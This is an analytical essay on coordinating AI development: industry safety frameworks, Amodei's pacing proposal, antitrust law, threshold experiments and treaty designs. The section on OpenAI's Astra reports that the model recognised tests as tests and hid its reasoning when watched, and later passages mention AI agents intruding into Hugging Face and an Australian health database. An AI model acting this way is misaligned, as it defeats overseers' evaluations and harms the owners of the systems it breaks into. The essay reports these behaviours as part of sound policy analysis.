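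Biologists gave up little by complying, since the moratorium lasted about seven months and delayed only some experiments. The field was small, many of its members depended on the same funders, and a biologist who broke the rules could hardly publish the results. The agreement was much weaker where those conditions were missing. The NIH could not compel private companies to follow its guidelines, although many did. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was building a secret programme to make biological weapons, partly with genetic engineering. Like the biologists of 1975, AI companies are few and know one another, but they have no common funder, don't need to publish, and would lose far more than a few months' work by holding back.

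### Editing human embryos

The norm against editing human embryos for birth had wide support among scientists, but it did not stop the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that such editing would be irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the CCR5 gene to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born in 2019.

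The wording of the norm was open to interpretation. A 2017 report by the American National Academies would have allowed trials against serious diseases under strict conditions, and He Jiankui presented his work as consistent with it. Few other scientists agreed, since doctors can protect the children of HIV-positive fathers without editing their genes. Chinese guidelines forbade what he did, but they carried no serious penalty. Several scientists abroad knew of his plans, and some advised him against them, but none spoke out publicly.

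The response to He Jiankui's experiment was much stronger than the efforts to prevent it. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Nobody has confirmed another birth from an edited embryo since. The norm therefore survived, backed by criminal law in China, although in 2025 American entrepreneurs founded companies that hope to edit embryos eventually.

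He Jiankui needed a small team and standard laboratory methods, and the harm fell on three children. A laboratory that trained a forbidden model would need far more money and people, so colleagues and suppliers would have more chances to notice. But punishing the laboratory afterwards would do little good if the model's weights were already circulating. He's colleagues stayed silent, which should also worry AI companies, because their safety depends partly on employees who are willing to report a breach.

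### The Seoul commitments

AI companies made their most explicit joint promise in May 2024, when sixteen of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. Each company agreed to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and to publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay below them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds.

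This is formally a red line on building AI as well as on releasing it, but each company decides where the line is. The commitments suggest consulting outside experts and governments about the thresholds, but nobody outside the company has to approve them. Each company also decides whether its safeguards are good enough and faces no penalty if it is wrong. By March 2025, shortly after the deadline, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's count.

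Zhipu's signing of the Seoul commitments shows that companies can join the same promise even when their governments are rivals. The other signatories can infer little from it about what Zhipu will do, because a vague threshold is easy to respect. In terms of the game, the commitments made each laboratory slightly more likely to hold back, but gave nobody a way to check whether the others were doing so.

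### Four companies' frameworks

A framework usually names several dangerous abilities, sets one or more thresholds for each, and lists the safeguards the company will need at each threshold. The four frameworks below differ most in what happens at the highest thresholds.

| Company and text | Highest threshold | What the company promises | If a rival does not hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (2026) | None that automatically stops training | Regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals | Some of the strongest safeguards are only recommendations for the whole industry |
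| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "Critical": unprecedented new ways of causing severe harm | To halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | It may lower its requirements |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Critical capability levels, one of them for automated AI research | Tighter security and a review of the safety case before release | Its own adoption may depend on others' |
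| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | "Critical": the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe | To stop development if it cannot reduce the risk | No explicit clause, but "uniquely" has a similar effect |

Meta's and OpenAI's texts come closest to the Seoul promise, since both provide for a halt in development. Meta's threshold, however, depends on what is already available, so a competitor can raise it by releasing a dangerous model first. If that model can help someone carry out a certain biological attack, an equally dangerous model from Meta no longer "uniquely" enables that attack.

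Google DeepMind's framework is the least like a red line. It describes its measures as recommendations for the industry and says they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them. This is especially true of security, because guarding one model's weights does little good if thieves can steal an equally capable model from another developer.

### How the clauses about rivals grew

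Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

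A year later, in version 2.0 of its policy (October 2024), Anthropic widened the exception. It could now lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. In February 2025 Google DeepMind made whether it would adopt its own measures depend partly on what others did. In April OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and not to add meaningfully to the overall risk.

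In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped the commitment to pause. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that protection against the most capable thieves, at a level set by the RAND Corporation, became a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic did not lower any safeguards it already had, and it promised to match a competitor's measures if they were more effective and cost about the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect in July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

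Initially, only an imminent global catastrophe would have released Anthropic from its promise to pause, but within two and a half years ordinary competition was enough. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every laboratory's safety promises worthless. GovAI's analysts also reacted rather negatively at first.

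There is a good argument for such clauses. In both columns of the payoff table, A does better by racing once B races, so a promise to hold back whatever happens is hard to believe. A promise to hold back as long as B does is more believable, and it gives B a reason to cooperate. But this works only if both sides can tell whether the condition holds. Under the companies' clauses, each company judges for itself whether a rival has crossed the line, usually without seeing the rival's internal work. A company could therefore relax its rules on mere suspicion, and others may take that as grounds to relax theirs.

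### A model above the highest threshold

The highest level of OpenAI's framework faced its first test on 7 August 2026, when the company concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have critical cyber abilities. This followed the attack on Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company suspended for two weeks reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and kept a significant number of other jobs on hold until it could move them to safer environments. It also extended its monitoring. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary was false, they were expected to pause the activity. The monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the models it covered by an estimated 20%.

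On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the critical threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. Rodriguez reports that outside testers had told the company they could not determine whether Astra was safe. The model recognised about half of its tests as tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading.

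The threshold therefore triggered an expensive response that OpenAI might otherwise have postponed, but it did not stop OpenAI from building the ability, and OpenAI alone decided when the response was sufficient. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was already rewriting the framework in August because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it. A company that changes its thresholds as its models reach them may have learned something about the risks or may just want to continue, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

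### The employees' statement

By that time, the laboratories' own staff were asking for outside help. Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' July letter to the American government, explains that help is needed because every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI.

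John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It matters in an assurance game because a laboratory that privately fears a catastrophe will still race if it thinks its rivals are unconcerned. A public list of signatories that includes Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist makes it harder to believe that rivals don't share the fear.

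The list does not show how widespread the concern is. Mowshowitz reprints a count from 28 July, when 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The employee totals came from LinkedIn and included all kinds of staff, so the share among senior researchers was probably higher. Hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed. The signatories disagree about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but prefers a plan to a panicked reaction.

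Nate Soares of MIRI found the text too timid. He objected that "security measures" would be useless against AI that improves itself, and that the phrase makes the problem look manageable with ordinary methods. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous but thinks the ambiguity was worth accepting to get so many signatures. The statement does not commit the companies to anything, so they could easily endorse it. OpenAI and Anthropic both did, and OpenAI's chief executive said that his company had helped with the wording.

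### Amodei's three steps and his rivals' replies

On 12 September Amodei proposed a more concrete plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Its first step is for every frontier company to admit permanent outside evaluators with access much like an employee's. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Anthropic's evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish what they found. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. With such evaluators, each laboratory in the payoff table could find out what the others were doing instead of guessing.

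In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four increasingly ambitious versions of this step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei prefers regulation to voluntary agreement because regulation also covers unwilling companies. But laws take time, so he wants the companies to start setting standards themselves, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

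Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only that "Dario is right". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a variation. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, so Musk was also agreeing with a business partner.

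These replies committed the companies to less than the headlines suggested. Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν* reports that two days later Altman explained that pacing does not mean stopping. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would limit releases but not the models that companies use to build their successors. Altman matched the promise of inspection, but none of the three promised a particular limit on capabilities or speed. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump and China's state media both rejected a slowdown.

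Amodei has a different way to bring competitors along, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In his second essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few of these messages, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This could quickly spread practices that take little money or time, and perhaps the embedded evaluators too. It is less likely to spread practices that slow a company down, such as the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic adopted in November, because a competitor that refuses to wait can gain a lead and use it to attract recruits instead.

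Mowshowitz also objects, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic's strategy requires it to race for superintelligence too, because a company has the most influence on others' standards when it is ahead. He says this encourages everyone else to race. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He attaches no threshold to that promise, so nobody outside the company could tell when it applied.

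### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI in general, so the accord is not about superintelligence in the sense of the proposed bans. Its text takes up a single page. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company promises four layers of control:

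- internal monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports

None of these layers contains a capability limit. Companies have to monitor what their models can do, but no result obliges them to stop training or withhold a model. The closest thing to a red line is the promise to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". It concerns behaviour, and the only consequence of a breach under the accord is that the company should fix the problem. A company with a monitoring team, an auditor and a board committee could build a superintelligence in the stricter sense and still comply fully.

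The accord also provides only weak assurance. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times.

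The agreement matters mostly for what it could lead to. All the signatories accept outside evaluation in principle, agree to meet regularly to set standards, and concede that it may make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the agreement "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility.

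The shared thresholds that OpenAI proposed two months later would supply part of what the accord lacks. At each threshold, every laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company does not specify where the first threshold lies or how a laboratory would pass it.

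### The antitrust problem

Competition law is a serious obstacle to any agreement between the companies. Section 1 of the American Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Normally it protects customers from firms that fix prices or divide up markets, but customers also lose out when firms agree to improve their products more slowly, because they wait longer for better ones. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss certain safety questions without the government having to take part.

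Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on public statements. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. It cites his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. It also cites Altman's announcement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and a colleague's confirmation the next day that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction, but they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

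The obvious weakness in their case is that, although the executives agreed that slowing down was a good idea, the public record contains no agreed speed or date and no promise not to build a particular model. If a court did find an agreement, though, a safety motive might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that Congress had chosen competition as its policy, and that an industry may not replace that policy with its own view of what is safe. A judge could treat a pact to slow AI the same way.

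Companies still have some lawful options. Each may slow down on its own, even if it hopes others will follow. They may also lobby together for a law, since American courts protect joint petitions to the government. Agreements on testing methods carry less legal risk than agreements on speed. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until the federal government acts. Constantin reports that companies cannot get individual exemptions in Europe because the EU abolished them in 2004.

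A red line set by law would avoid most of these difficulties, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement with each other. The waiver would mainly be useful until such a law exists. Agreements with a definite limit and a way to check compliance would reassure laboratories most, but without a waiver they are also the most likely to end up in court.

### Whether pacing protects the incumbents

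Critics on the American right see the proposals as a way for the leading companies to protect themselves. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush newcomers who cannot afford to comply, and that the unmentioned targets may be open models, which threaten Anthropic's business. It also questions the evaluators' independence, writing that METR receives money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to be another evaluator. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) recalls that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 as too dangerous in 2019, when Amodei was the company's research director, although the model looks primitive today.

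Amodei's wording gives the critics some support. He recommends coordinated pacing partly because it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every leading company trained fewer new models, each could save billions and keep its customers, which is much how an ordinary cartel works.

The strongest reply is that a well-designed limit would restrict the leaders. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier doesn't delay a company that is behind, and gives it time to catch up. A start-up that adapts an existing model would not have to wait. Fixed costs, such as permanent evaluators, are a bigger problem for small companies, but a law could exempt anyone below a certain level of compute or capability. A company's interest in a rule also doesn't prove that the danger is imaginary. Many signatories of the employees' statement own shares in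 companies whose value depends on rapid progress, and some outside critics with nothing to gain want much stricter limits than Amodei does.

The charge is more convincing against private agreements than against laws. If a handful of companies agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI and pay the people who check it, outsiders, including other laboratories, have little reason to believe that they chose the limit for safety. The supervisors in Amodei's banking comparison answer to a public authority, and evaluators of AI companies would be more credible if they did too.

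## How governments could agree on one line

A red line set by law would avoid the antitrust problem, but rival governments trust each other no more than rival laboratories do. Governments would also have to choose a line without knowing when AI becomes dangerous. Experiments by two environmental economists suggest that this uncertainty alone can ruin an agreement.

### Cooperating without knowing where the danger begins

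Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. But if the group bought too few, a "catastrophe" cost every player about €15. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

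Half of the groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, and 18 of those 20 groups reached it. The other two failed because one player in each bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. The remaining groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, and a spinning wheel on a screen set the number after they had bought their chips. Sixteen of those 20 groups bought so few chips that they were certain to lose. The other four still had at least an 80% chance of losing, and all four lost. However, groups that knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20 cooperated about as well as groups that knew it would be exactly €15.

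Players' incentives explain the difference. If all ten players in a group with a known threshold of 150 chips buy 15 each, they reach it exactly. A player who buys one fewer €1 chip saves €1 but loses €15, so nobody wants to. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to each player, and the chip also pays each of them 5 cents. The buyer spends €1 to gain 20 cents, so everyone would rather leave the buying to the others, even though the chip gains the group €2 in total. The uncertain groups proposed higher targets than the rest, about 167 chips on average instead of about 150, but bought fewer than 80.

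The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/*w*. Buying it is worthwhile for the individual player when

15 ÷ *w* ≥ 1 − 0.05, that is, when *w* ≤ 15.8

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150 chips.

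| Where the threshold could lie | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 (the other six had at least a 30% chance) | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed, as predicted, when the range increased from 10 chips to 20. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so the later paper probably reuses the data from those groups, and only the three middle rows are new evidence.

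Governments know far less about where AI becomes dangerous than these players knew about their threshold. Existing treaty proposals set widely different limits on training compute, and agreeing on one number would not settle where the danger begins. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would know what counts as a breach, but a government just below the limit would have no particular reason to think that going over it would cause a catastrophe. Fear of catastrophe would not keep governments below the limit, so the agreement itself would have to penalize crossing it. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, whose parties restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out. Once enough countries had joined, staying out cost more than it saved.

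The experiments may understate the chance of cooperation on AI, because the tolerable range grows with the size of the loss. If the catastrophe had cost each player €150, the formula would have allowed a range of about 158 chips, so even the groups facing a range of 100 to 200 could have cooperated. Governments that expected human extinction might therefore hold back without knowing where the danger begins, but they would all have to expect a loss on that scale. The players in Magdeburg all knew that a catastrophe would cost them at least €10, though they may not have known the exact amount. President Trump, by contrast, dismisses the idea that AI could kill everyone.

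Agreeing on AI is harder than the game in another way. The players' chips are added together, so a player who gives more can make up for one who gives less. But if a single superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe, restraint by every other state can't make up for one state building it.

### Who would have to join first

The United States and China would have to agree first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Their draft agreement therefore begins with an Executive Council of the United States and China, which could later admit other states with significant power over AI development. A separate technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections.

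Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the agreement quickly, because better algorithms can weaken a compute limit within a year or two. Other states would therefore have to accept limits that two governments could rewrite. Scher and colleagues expect most of them to join anyway because of American and Chinese influence, and would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Only states that joined could operate chips that might otherwise be used to build superintelligence.

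An agreement also needs a rule for when it takes effect, and a badly chosen rule can keep a treaty out of force for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 lists 44 states that must all ratify it. Several have not, including the United States and China, so it still isn't in force. The Montreal Protocol required only eleven ratifications, from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, and it took effect less than sixteen months after its adoption.

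For AI, the natural equivalent is a share of computing capacity. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece, gives the United States roughly 75% of the world total, China 15% and the European Union about 5%. If these figures are right, a requirement of 90% would bring the agreement into force as soon as the United States and China had both ratified it. Smaller states could also join, but none could delay the start. The drawback is that either the United States or China could block the agreement alone, though a halt without one of them would not last long anyway.

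Scher and colleagues propose stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, since they do not expect governments to sign all of this at once. They also expect that the terms might be divided among several treaties, as happened with nuclear weapons, and that many of the numbers would go into annexes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, for example, left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

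### How the agreement would end

A state will hesitate to sign if it cannot tell how long it will be bound. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compared the exit clauses of earlier arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none specifies what achievement would end the treaty. Most of the clauses set terms for a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Under the START treaty of 1991, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, a party could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. New START, its successor, shortened the notice to three months.

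Scher and colleagues would keep their halt until building superintelligence was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Their suggested conditions include:

- a field of alignment research, the study of how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, that has been solving its problems for years
- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models
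- a single, globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution

Governments might add mass unemployment or the concentration of power to the problems that must be solved before they lift a ban. Most people would want to know whether these conditions had been met, but each requires judgement, and a state that liked the ban could always decide there was too little consensus to lift it.

Finke looks for conditions for lifting the limits that reflect the real risk, that everyone can verify, that leave states enough sovereignty and that have worked before. No candidate does well on all four. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but has no connection to the risk, and companies could spend the final year preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the risk better, but a government that weighs unemployment against extinction differently might refuse to follow it. Requiring a long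 period without AI accidents would give someone who wanted to keep the limits a reason to cause an accident. A quiet period under the limits would also be weak evidence of what would happen without them.

Finke's recommendation postpones the choice. If China and the NATO members signed, the limits would apply for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose parties agreed to study damage to the ozone layer before they agreed on limits. Finke puts the limits first because AI moves much faster.

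This is a sensible way to start an agreement between states that disagree about the danger, but it has two weaknesses. First, a government that wanted the limits to lapse would apparently only have to reject every proposal and then refuse the extension. Second, a fixed compute limit would hardly stay effective for five years. Even if algorithms improved only threefold a year, a permitted training run at the end of that period would achieve as much as one 243 times as large at the start. Finke acknowledges that such a limit slows AI without stopping it, and considers how to raise it, but the parties would first need a way to lower it.

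A state could also leave early, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke imagines an outsider that suddenly acquires enough chips to match the leading parties. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the parties could start work again before the outsider overtook them. The same clause would be dangerous if a superpower that already had its data centres used it. It could announce its departure, prepare everything on paper and begin a forbidden training run on the day the notice expired. The others would have four months to change its mind, which is longer than New START allowed but very short for diplomacy.

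Withdrawals from treaties have caused trouble before. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and many parties still do not recognise its withdrawal. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. That would reassure the other parties, but a government afraid of being trapped might refuse to join.

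### The diplomacy of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, they have not agreed on any, and nothing suggests that they are about to. The organisers did not endorse a specific line, so governments could support the appeal without having a text to negotiate.

The United Nations launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, with annual meetings of governments and other participants beginning in Geneva in July 2026. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the subjects as the safe development of AI, the needs of developing countries, the compatibility of national rules, and social and economic effects. Participants could discuss red lines under this agenda, but it does not oblige them to negotiate any.

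By September, far more governments were paying attention to AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five speakers four years earlier. On 23 September, France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged there because AI makes knowledge of cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the Council and called for international cooperation.

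The most concrete result came from Xi Jinping's visit to Trump in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November. Before the summit, the American treasury secretary had spoken of a formal mechanism that would cover out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. But the White House document does not specify which agencies will run the channel, how it will work or which incidents should trigger a call, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

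A hotline is useful even without a red line. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would need to find out quickly whether it was under attack. The hotline could let Washington explain before anyone retaliated. But it does not limit what either side may build, and neither does the November 2024 understanding that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. That understanding does show that the two governments can agree on a narrow danger while competing in other areas.

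The United States and China have not fully agreed even on vocabulary. The White House announced that both leaders would use "super intelligence" for the technology in general, while *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, still calls it artificial intelligence. If the American usage spreads, negotiators of a ban on superintelligence will need another name for what they want to ban.

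### What Washington and Beijing object to

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". He accepted international dialogue as long as it did not turn into global governance. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he argued that the American people's representatives will make their laws, and that other countries should do the same for their own people. He also sees no reason for a pause, because he thinks Washington has already acted responsibly by testing new models with the laboratories and coordinating fixes for software flaws.

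Trump's objection is more about strategy. He told the General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and after the summit he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He thinks China wants to stop American progress because China is at least a year behind, perhaps two. Finke uses an estimate of about seven months for the gap.

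The argument about accountability has some merit. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, two governments could change rules that bind American companies, and voters might struggle to hold anyone responsible. But national laws give no say to people in other countries who bear the consequences. On the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australians cannot vote on how the United States regulates OpenAI. Taken alone, the argument about the lead is stronger, since Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up that lead. They think the danger justifies the loss, but Trump doesn't believe in the danger.

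Washington also intervenes in AI at home. An essay arguing for a global moratorium on superintelligence, published in the online magazine Persuasion, describes how the administration set up voluntary reviews of models before release and used export controls to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. The administration therefore objects mainly to shared authority. If it came to see the danger differently, it might more readily accept a treaty that let two states keep their own regulators than a UN agency.

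China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Xi said during the summit that the technology must develop under human control. Neither position commits China to a particular limit. China could claim that almost any system with an operator is under human control.

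Inspection is the harder problem for Beijing. Analysts at Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, argue that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. That is their reading of China's interests, not an official Chinese statement, but most governments would be reluctant to show a rival their best models. A limit on capabilities fits the danger better than a limit on compute, but China would find it harder to accept because inspectors would need access to the model to check it.

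### A standards body instead of a treaty

Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI. In *Foreign Affairs*, Trager (2026) instead proposes an international body that would publish safety standards, check whether countries had adopted them and certify those that had. Members would trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards.

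His main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. G7 leaders created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. The task force assesses whether each country's laws and regulators stop money laundering, rather than inspecting banks itself, and puts the countries that fail on a grey or black list. Banks then avoid customers there, because a bank that mishandles a risky customer can be fined billions and lose access to dollar payments. Membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply the rules. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the task force adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks.

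An AI body could work similarly. Its members might require every country to make developers accept outside monitoring and safety tests, to forbid models that pose serious biological risks, and to allow recursive self-improvement only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it. These standards would be published requirements, so they could include an exact threshold. Anyone could check whether a country had adopted them by reading its laws. To check whether companies obeyed, the body would use data from firms that rent out computing power and information that developers agreed to share.

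| | Treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues | Standards body proposed by Trager |
|---|---|---|
| How it begins | The United States and China agree on a treaty | A declaration at a summit or by ministers |
| Who checks the companies | International inspectors and the parties' own intelligence services | National regulators |
| What it limits | Training compute and research that advances towards superintelligence | Whatever its members put into the standards |
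| Likely speed | Stages, once both governments fear superintelligence | A few months, in Trager's estimate |

The proposal removes much of the difficulty with China, since no foreign inspector would need to see a model. It also comes closer than a treaty to meeting Kratsios's demand that countries legislate for themselves, although he might still regard a body that grades American law as global governance. Before the current crisis, Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) had proposed certifying jurisdictions instead of companies, with controls on both imports and exports.

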